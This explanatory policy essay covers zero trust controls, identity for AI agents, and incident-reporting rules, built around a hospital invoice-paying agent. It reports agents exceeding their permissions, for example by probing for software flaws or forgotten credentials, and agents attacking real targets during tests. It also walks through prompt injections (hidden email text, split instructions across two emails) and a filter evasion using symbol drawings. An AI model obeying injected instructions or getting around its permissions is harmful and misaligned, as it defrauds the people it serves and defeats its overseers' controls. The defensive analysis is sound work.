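In NIST's design, every request for a resource, such as a database or a payment system, must pass through a gate called the policy enforcement point. The gate refers the request to the policy decision point, which has two parts. The policy engine compares the request with the organisation's rules and allows or refuses it. The policy administrator then instructs the gate to open the connection or keep it closed. The gate also monitors open connections and can cut them off.

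NIST's draft guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) lists the evidence the policy engine uses: the requester's identity and role, the device's health and credentials, the resource's sensitivity, the user's location, and whether the user is behaving as usual.

The rules should follow the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its task needs. Each grant of access covers one resource and lasts for one session. A nurse logged in to see the staff rota would therefore have to pass a new check to open a patient's record.

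Rose and colleagues apply these rules to "subjects", which include people, applications and other non-human entities, so an AI agent fits the design in principle. But as Campbell points out, the guidance does not mention model files, the origin of training data or attacks on a model in use.

### An agent that reads email and pays invoices

Imagine a hospital's accounts department has an agent that reads invoices sent by email and pays them. The hospital keeps a register of approved suppliers and their bank details. The agent finds a £4,000 invoice from a cleaning company. The table shows how a well-designed zero trust system might handle the agent's requests.

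| The agent's request | Evidence the policy engine uses | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices mailbox | The agent's own credential, the state of the server it runs on, and the department it works for | Allow reading only |
| Look up the cleaning company's bank details | The same, and whether paying invoices requires the register | Allow reading only |
| Pay £4,000 to the account in the register | The same, and whether the payee, the order and the £5,000 limit match | Allow |
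| Pay £4,000 to a different account | The same, and the account is missing from the register | Refuse, or hold for a member of staff |
| Change the bank details in the register | The agent's task doesn't require this | Refuse |

Now suppose the email is malicious. It looks like the cleaning company's invoice, but it contains hidden text telling the agent to send the money to an attacker's account, and the model follows the instruction. The agent still has a genuine credential and runs on a healthy server, and the hospital has authorised it to pay invoices. A policy engine that considered only those facts would approve the payment. The rule in the fourth row blocks the payment because it also checks which account will receive the money.

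The attacker might then try to have the agent change the register before paying. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a similar failure in a hypothetical purchasing agent, whose developers save time by giving it an existing account with broad permissions. During a data-correction routine, the agent changes suppliers' bank details, and the finance system approves the changes automatically. The hospital's agent can't do this because it can only read the register.

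The hospital could also record where the agent's information came from. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes tracking the origin of prompts and data to inform decisions about what an agent may do. A rule that blocked payments after the agent had read any outside email would stop all its work, since the invoices are outside emails. A better rule would let an email supply the invoice number but never the bank account. CaMeL applies a similar idea to the data inside an agent's plan.

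These rules limit how much damage the attacker can do, even though they don't make the model any harder to fool. If the model obeys one malicious email in 100, then

average loss per malicious email ≤ 0.01 × the most the agent can pay out

An agent that can send £500,000 to any account could lose up to £5,000 per malicious email on average. If the rules cap the loss at £5,000, the average falls to at most £50.

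### Giving agents an identity of their own

None of this works unless the policy engine can distinguish the agent from the clerk it works for. If the agent logs in with the clerk's password, the log will record that the clerk paid the attacker. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it.

The type of credential matters too. Many developers give an agent a long-lived API key, a kind of password for programs. The key works for anyone who has a copy, and developers often leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs. NIST recommends credentials that expire quickly and cover only a narrow task. One existing technique also requires the holder to prove possession of a separate secret key, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it. Another lets a program request permission for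 a very specific action. For example, the hospital's agent could ask to pay £4,000 to one account, where an older system might only offer permission to "make payments".

NIST is still working out how to combine these parts for agents. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, how an agent could convey the intent behind an action, and how to limit the harm after a prompt injection succeeds. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The project initially covers agents inside an organisation, not those from untrusted outside sources. It would cover the hospital's agent, but not an unknown supplier's agent trying to negotiate with it.

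Some of the work has since progressed. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that programs present to one another. In October it published design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, had already issued guidance in March, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

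Practice is further behind. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, told NIST of a gap between what people and agents expect of identity systems and what organisations have installed. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in August, five years after the executive order on zero trust, the US government had no unified way to establish an agent's identity across agencies.

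### Extending the checks to models and training data

The hospital's checks begin when its agent makes a request. By then, someone could already have poisoned the model's training data or replaced the model file. Campbell therefore proposes a reference architecture, a general plan that organisations can adapt, with four layers of checks. The layers cover the training data, the supply chain that delivers the model, the process for building and releasing it, and the model in use. For each layer, Campbell specifies where to enforce the rules and which records, such as digital signatures and logs, an auditor should be able to see.

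Before the hospital's server loaded a new model, for example, it would check the supplier's signature to confirm that nobody had altered the file. This check addresses threats like the one researchers disclosed in early 2025, in which models that attackers had uploaded to the sharing site Hugging Face ran malicious code as soon as someone loaded them.

But if the supplier unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, the damaged model would still have a valid signature. Campbell acknowledges that nobody can verify a model just by examining its code. The proposal is most useful against tampering between the supplier and the customer, and much less useful against the supplier's earlier mistakes.

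### Permitted actions can still do harm

In the invoice example, the agent's identity was genuine throughout the attack. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) reports that several identity companies and industry bodies are trying to close the gap between knowing who an agent is and knowing what it is authorized to do. Even when both are known perfectly, an agent can still use its authority badly.

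An approved supplier could, for example, send the hospital a £4,900 invoice for work it never did, and the invoice would pass every check unless someone had to confirm that the work was done. A human clerk might make the same mistake, but the agent could make it hundreds of times before anyone looked at the accounts.

Several permitted actions can also add up to a harmful one. An agent might have good reasons to read salary records and to send emails, but a malicious message could get it to email the salaries to a stranger. To prevent this, the policy engine would have to consider the two requests together. One reader of NIST's August post commented that permissions limit what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access.

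NIST also warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may look for ways around them, such as a software flaw or a forgotten password that still works. A hospital that applies zero trust to its agent therefore also has to find and cancel old credentials on systems the agent was never supposed to access.

Least privilege is hardest to apply to the most useful agents. A hospital can list the access an agent needs to pay an invoice, but not all the access it needs to "sort out our problems with suppliers". Granting broad access in advance gives up much of the protection, but with narrow access the agent will keep stopping to ask for more.

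### The cost of constant checks

Automatic checks can be fast. If an invoice takes 20 requests and each check takes a twentieth of a second, the checks add one second to the job. Human approval takes far longer. If a clerk has to approve 200 of the agent's payments a day and reads each for 15 seconds, that takes 50 minutes.

A busy clerk will probably stop reading the approval requests. NIST compares this with a known attack on login systems, in which a criminal sends someone one approval request after another until they accept. An agent that asks too often can train people to click "allow" even without an attacker. The hospital would then have a record of human approval for every payment, but little evidence that anyone had checked the payments.

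It makes more sense to save human approval for unusual requests, such as a payment to a new account. If there are only two of those a day, the clerk has time to phone the supplier. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves an agent's actions in advance. That works well for predictable tasks like paying invoices, but less well when the agent has to decide what to do as it goes along.

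### The evidence that zero trust reduces breaches

The main publications on zero trust offer designs and demonstrations more than measurements. In 2020, Rose and colleagues listed how attackers would respond to zero trust as one gap in existing knowledge. NIST later worked with 24 collaborators on a practical guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, which describes example systems. These systems are good evidence that organisations can build zero trust with products already on sale, but not that they have fewer breaches when they do. For AI, Campbell demonstrates the four-layer design with a scenario, which shows how the design is supposed to work but not how it performs against real attackers.

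The reasoning behind zero trust is still fairly strong. If an intruder needs to pass a separate check for each system, a single stolen password should do less damage. The benefit is much harder to measure. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and older defences, so researchers can't easily sort them into adopters and non-adopters. Comparisons would also have the same selection problem as the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials, because the keenest adopters are likely to have more money and security staff.

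An experiment could avoid these problems. Researchers could build two copies of a hospital network that differ only in their zero trust controls, let the same AI model attack both, and compare how far it got. To test the protection against prompt injection, they could send the invoice agent in each copy the same malicious emails and compare the money lost. They should also count the legitimate invoices that each copy failed to pay, because a system that refused every payment would lose nothing to fraud.

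### A norm that depends on standards

Zero trust overlaps with technical standards, because NIST has documented it in detail and ETSI's baseline already requires least privilege for connected AI systems.

Zero trust as a norm still differs from a technical standard, but only in degree. Rose and colleagues call zero trust "a set of guiding principles" and not a single architecture, and NIST describes its practical guide as voluntary and without statutory authority. A company can therefore apply the principles to a new kind of agent without waiting for anyone to revise a document. But a government can also make the principles compulsory for its agencies, as the 2021 order shows.

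Zero trust also depends on technical standards. If the hospital's agent has to prove its identity to a bank's payment system, both sides must use the same credential format. Most of the tools that Booth and colleagues consider for agents are published specifications, including OAuth, which lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. Standards groups are still working on some of the newer parts. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that agent identity was a recurring theme in several groups at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An organisation can adopt zero trust inside its own network today, but to use it with other organisations, it has to wait for the kind of agreement that critics find too slow.

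Buyers have a similar difficulty. In 2020, Rose and colleagues listed the lack of common terms for designing, planning and buying zero trust systems as an obstacle to adoption. The hospital would learn more by asking suppliers whether the agent can edit the supplier register than by asking them for "zero trust". An auditor can check the answer in a few minutes.

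## Ways to keep security requirements current

Zero trust limits the damage when an attack succeeds, but someone still has to find out about new attacks and respond to them. Some proposals give this job to each organisation that runs an AI system. Others rely on government agencies or industry groups to publish what they learn, or on laws that make developers report serious incidents.

### Looking for attacks before attackers do

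When NIST announced Vassilev's proof about guardrails in June 2026, it recommended that organisations treat AI security as continuous work rather than "one and done". It advised them to keep a permanent red team searching for new adversarial prompts, harden their guardrails against each one the team finds, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack gets through. An organisation can change its guardrails within hours because no committee has to approve the change.

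Suppose the red team for a hospital's chatbot finds that the filter misses a forbidden word drawn in keyboard symbols, one of the techniques that Vassilev lists. The supplier could block that drawing, but an attacker could then draw the word in another style. It would be much better to have the filter turn any such drawing into text before checking it, because that could stop the whole family of attacks.

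Vassilev writes that updating a policy with newly found prompts "may be effective" but reports no experiment. Tests by others have had mixed results. Anthropic's newer safeguards for browser agents let through far fewer adaptive attacks than its older ones, but MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on known attacks, almost always failed against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

NIST's aim is to make attacks too expensive, which a simple formula can illustrate:

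cost of finding a working attack ≈ cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If each attempt costs £1 and one in 100 succeeds, finding a working attack costs about £100. An update that cuts the success rate to one in 1,000 raises the cost to £1,000, which would deter a thief who expects to steal £500. But Vassilev warns that once attackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it elsewhere soon after. If the same prompt works at 20 hospitals, the thief can expect to steal £10,000, so the attack is profitable again. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to share what their red teams find.

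With a recovery plan, a team can start to recover before it has found the attack. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), from a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. It recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. For an agent that pays invoices, the plan might be to let it prepare payments but have a clerk approve each one. The plan should also name who can order this, so that nobody has to work it out during an attack.

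### NIST's catalogue of attacks and its "zero drafts"

An organisation that can't afford its own research can learn about new attacks from a reference document, if someone keeps it current. NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI is a good test of whether this happens, because NIST said in March 2025 that it planned to update the catalogue every year.

It has not quite managed this. The first two editions came out on 4 January 2024 and 24 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology’s guidance on adversarial machine learning threats*. A draft of the third, which concentrates on agents, followed on 9 November 2026, and NIST is taking comments on it until 18 December. The gaps were almost 15 months and more than 19 months. The catalogue has still changed faster than an ISO standard normally would. It has only five named authors, from NIST, Northeastern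 University, the company ElevenLabs and AISI, and they don't need the votes of national standards bodies.

The catalogue contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with it. It is useful to a standards committee mostly for its index, which gives each attack an identifier. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev explained that other documents can use the index to refer to individual attacks, and that companies can use it to build tools for checking compliance. A hospital's contract could require tests against a list of attacks, each given by its identifier, and the hospital could add to the list when NIST describes a new attack. The November draft has a separate index for attacks on agents.

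NIST's "zero drafts" are meant to speed up formal standards by giving committees a nearly complete text to start from. NIST collects suggestions from anyone interested, writes a thorough draft, revises it after comments, and then proposes it to a standards body.

The pilot project began in March 2025, and NIST released its first full public draft 16 months later, in July 2026. That draft covers documentation for AI models and datasets. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) notes that the draft's templates could help organisations that lack the resources to write their own. The draft on the other pilot topic, testing and evaluation, has only reached the outline stage, and NIST does not intend it to focus on specific test methods.

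Zero drafts can probably save only part of the time it takes to develop a standard. ISO/IEC 27090 was published about two and a half years after the committee voted on its draft, and a better first draft would not have removed the later rounds of comments and voting. NIST also expects standards bodies to change its drafts. ETSI's quick adoption of the British code of practice is encouraging, but ETSI had chosen broad principles that few people disputed.

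### The October 2026 practices for incidents

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on what to do when an agent gets out of control. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision.

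The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. To prepare, a developer should limit each agent's access, route any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build a way to shut the agent down quickly. The developer should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in its security. The agencies recommend running drills, and checking and strengthening containment before restarting an agent after an incident.

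This advice responds to real events. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had attacked real targets during tests. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's limits. They count a malicious prompt as an instruction. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network on its own initiative during a test therefore causes a control incident. If hidden text in an email leads it to do so, the agencies don't treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident.

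The practices therefore mainly address a problem other than prompt injection, although many of the measures would help with both. For example, a monitored gateway can stop an agent from sending out patient records whether an attacker or the agent itself started the transfer.

The agencies can revise the document, marked version 1.0, without a vote by national standards bodies, and they expect its details to change as the technology progresses. They base much of the advice on established cyber security practice, but they have no record yet of whether developers that follow it have fewer or less serious incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), about a May event with more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as needing more work.

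Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the advice leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do recommend that developers set up a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents, and one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. But the advice is voluntary and is for the organisation that runs the agent. If somebody else's agent breaks into a hospital, the advice gives the hospital no right to a warning, to the agent's logs or to help with repairs.

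### Sharing near misses through SAFE

Developers could also warn one another about security problems. On 4 August 2026, members of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, and analysts would look for common causes. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for anyone to use.

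Near misses may be the most useful incidents to report. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that an agent which probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, though other organisations running similar systems need to know how it behaved. Krell also pointed out that existing systems for reporting software flaws fit agents badly, because there is often no patch to issue.

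SAFE was still a proposal in August, so there is no evidence about how well it works. Its speed would depend on how soon members report. A company may hesitate to tell competitors about its failures. Confidentiality reduces this problem, but a company can still benefit from other members' reports without contributing any. With so many members, it may also be hard to keep details of an unfixed weakness away from attackers.

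A smaller group might find it easier to keep security requirements current. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced AI developers, shares information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, according to its slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*. But a small supplier outside the group would have to wait for someone to pass on what its members learned.

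### What developers must report by law

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. According to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, a report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model used inside the company.

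New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report a qualifying incident after they identify it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Lawmakers weakened the final version by dropping a requirement for outside audits and lowering the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The insurance publisher IRMI explains that victims can't sue under the Act. The state's attorney general and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will enforce it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

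These deadlines are short, but few new attacks would trigger them. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the California State Assembly's analysis describes these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A new kind of prompt injection that let thieves take £4,000 from a hospital would fall far below those thresholds.

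Even when a developer reports an incident, other defenders may learn little from it. California exempts the reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary that omits anything that would compromise a developer's security. Other companies might not read about an attack reported in February 2027 until 2028. The state can pass reports to the federal government sooner, but the law is better suited to informing officials than to helping other companies fix the same weakness.

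*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to write a case, before releasing an advanced system, for why it doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment and investigate the cause.

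A newly discovered jailbreak could qualify under this definition before it hurt anyone, which would give defenders more time. But a red team that finds 50 jailbreaks a week might have to send a notice for each. The agency would need a way to pick out the serious ones, or its staff would soon stop reading the notices carefully.

### One new attack under three kinds of rule

Suppose researchers publish a new class of attack on day 0. An attacker splits a malicious instruction between two emails, each harmless by itself, and an agent that reads both carries out the instruction. A hospital's invoice agent is vulnerable because its filter checks one email at a time. The agent can also pay any account, which a well-designed zero trust system would prevent.

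Under a standard with a fixed list of tests, the agent's supplier has no duty to act until a committee adds the attack to the list. If a revision takes three years, which is normal for ISO, the committee adds it around day 1,095. The supplier might have longer if its certificate isn't due for renewal then.

Suppose the standard has a separate annex of tests that is updated every 90 days, roughly as often as AIUC-1 changes. The annex's editors need 30 days to write a reliable test, and suppliers have 30 days to pass it once it appears. At best, the test appears 30 days after the researchers publish, and suppliers must pass it by day 60. If the researchers publish 29 days before an update, the test misses that update by one day and appears on day 119, so the deadline is day 149.

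Under a duty to monitor and update, the supplier might have to check for new attacks every week, test its agent within two days of learning about one, and contain any weakness within another day. It would learn of the split emails by day 7 and have to contain the problem by day 10, for instance by having a clerk approve every payment. A permanent fix could take several more weeks.

To compare the costs, suppose that one such attack arrives each day from day 0, one in 100 works, and each success costs the hospital £4,000. The expected loss is then £40 a day.

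| Type of requirement | Supplier must act by | Hospital's expected loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of tests | Day 1,095 or later | £43,800 or more |
| Standard with a quarterly annex | Day 60 to day 149 | £2,400 to £5,960 |
| Duty to monitor and update | Day 10 | £400 |

The table shows only what each rule requires, and a good supplier wouldn't wait three years to fix a known weakness. Real standards don't always fit one row. For example, ETSI's general requirement to withstand adversarial attacks would arguably cover the split emails from day 0, but ETSI sets no deadline for dealing with them. The monitoring duty's advantage comes largely from the example's precise time limits. If the duty only required the supplier to act "promptly", the last row would have no date.

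The attackers might also find the weakness first and keep it secret. None of these deadlines would then start until someone noticed, perhaps because the supplier's red team discovered the attack or the hospital spotted a strange payment. Allowing the agent to pay only registered suppliers would prevent most of the loss under all three rules.

### Enforcement, cost and box-ticking

Buyers with enough bargaining power can make voluntary norms like these enforceable by writing them into contracts. A law can also require a company to keep its own rules current. Under SB 53, large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they revisit and update them, including what triggers an update. They must review the frameworks every year, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. However, each company still decides how demanding its framework is.

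Another objection is that requirements that keep changing are hard to audit. An auditor can handle the changes if every version has a date and the certificate names the version. Two auditors who check an agent against the January 2027 tests should then get similar results, even if the April tests differ. The buyer still has to check the date, and the supplier has to pay for another assessment whenever an important test changes.

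Vassilev concedes that constant monitoring "may be expensive", and the cost is a serious problem for small companies. If a red team costs £300,000 a year, a large developer could easily afford it, but a supplier with annual sales of £1 million could not. If 100 small suppliers shared the team, each would pay £3,000 a year. Each supplier's products would get less individual attention, but the suppliers could at least test for known attacks.

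Lawmakers have mostly avoided this problem by aiming at large companies. SB 53 focuses on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. That spares small suppliers the expense, but it doesn't protect a hospital that buys an agent from one of them.

Critics can object that a vague duty invites box-ticking. A company required to "monitor emerging threats" could subscribe to a newsletter without reading it. To make that harder, a standard could require the company to record when it learned of each attack, when it tested its system and when it contained the problem. An auditor could then ask for the records of a few attacks from the past year. Better still, the auditor could run an unannounced drill with a new but harmless attack and time the response.

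Good records don't prove that a company tested well, since it might react within a day but run only one weak test. A duty to monitor works better alongside a shared set of tests, so some kind of standard is still needed.

### A stable core with an annex that changes

ETSI's companion documents and the modules that Wasi and colleagues propose already separate lasting duties from details that change. For AI security, the core of a standard might read:

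*The supplier shall pass every test in the current annex within 30 days of publication. If the supplier learns that a new attack works on its system, it shall contain the weakness within 48 hours.*

A committee would agree on this text slowly and rarely change it. A smaller group of testers would maintain the annex, using identifiers from NIST's catalogue to show which attack each test covers. If SAFE starts operating, the testers could learn from its members' reports about attacks they would otherwise miss. The second sentence of the core would protect customers while the testers write a new test.

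The annex shouldn't publish every test in full. Suppliers could train their defences on the published examples, and those defences could then fail against slight variations, as several did in Nasr and colleagues' experiments. The testers could publish the type of attack and some examples, keep other examples for the assessors, and replace the unpublished ones regularly.

This design also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the tests, because they can make a product fail without changing the core. CEN and CENELEC met strong opposition when they let small groups finish overdue draft standards for the AI Act. People might be more willing to accept a small group if it could change only the tests, if the core limited how demanding those tests could be, and if suppliers could appeal against a faulty one. In the EU, the Commission would presumably have to cite a new annex before suppliers who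 followed it gained a presumption of conformity, so some delay would remain.

California has a version of this design in law, although only for reporting incidents. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are about as strict as the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, which counts as complying with SB 53 unless it fails to do what the document requires, in which case it breaks California law. New York's new office can also approve federal laws or guidance as alternatives, according to Davis Polk.

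Voluntary guidance can become enforceable this way for a developer that chooses it, and federal officials can update the guidance without waiting for California's legislature. They could also weaken it, but the Office of Emergency Services must withdraw the designation if the guidance no longer meets the law's conditions. A security standard could apply the same safeguard to its annex by letting the committee reject any version that tests less than the core requires.
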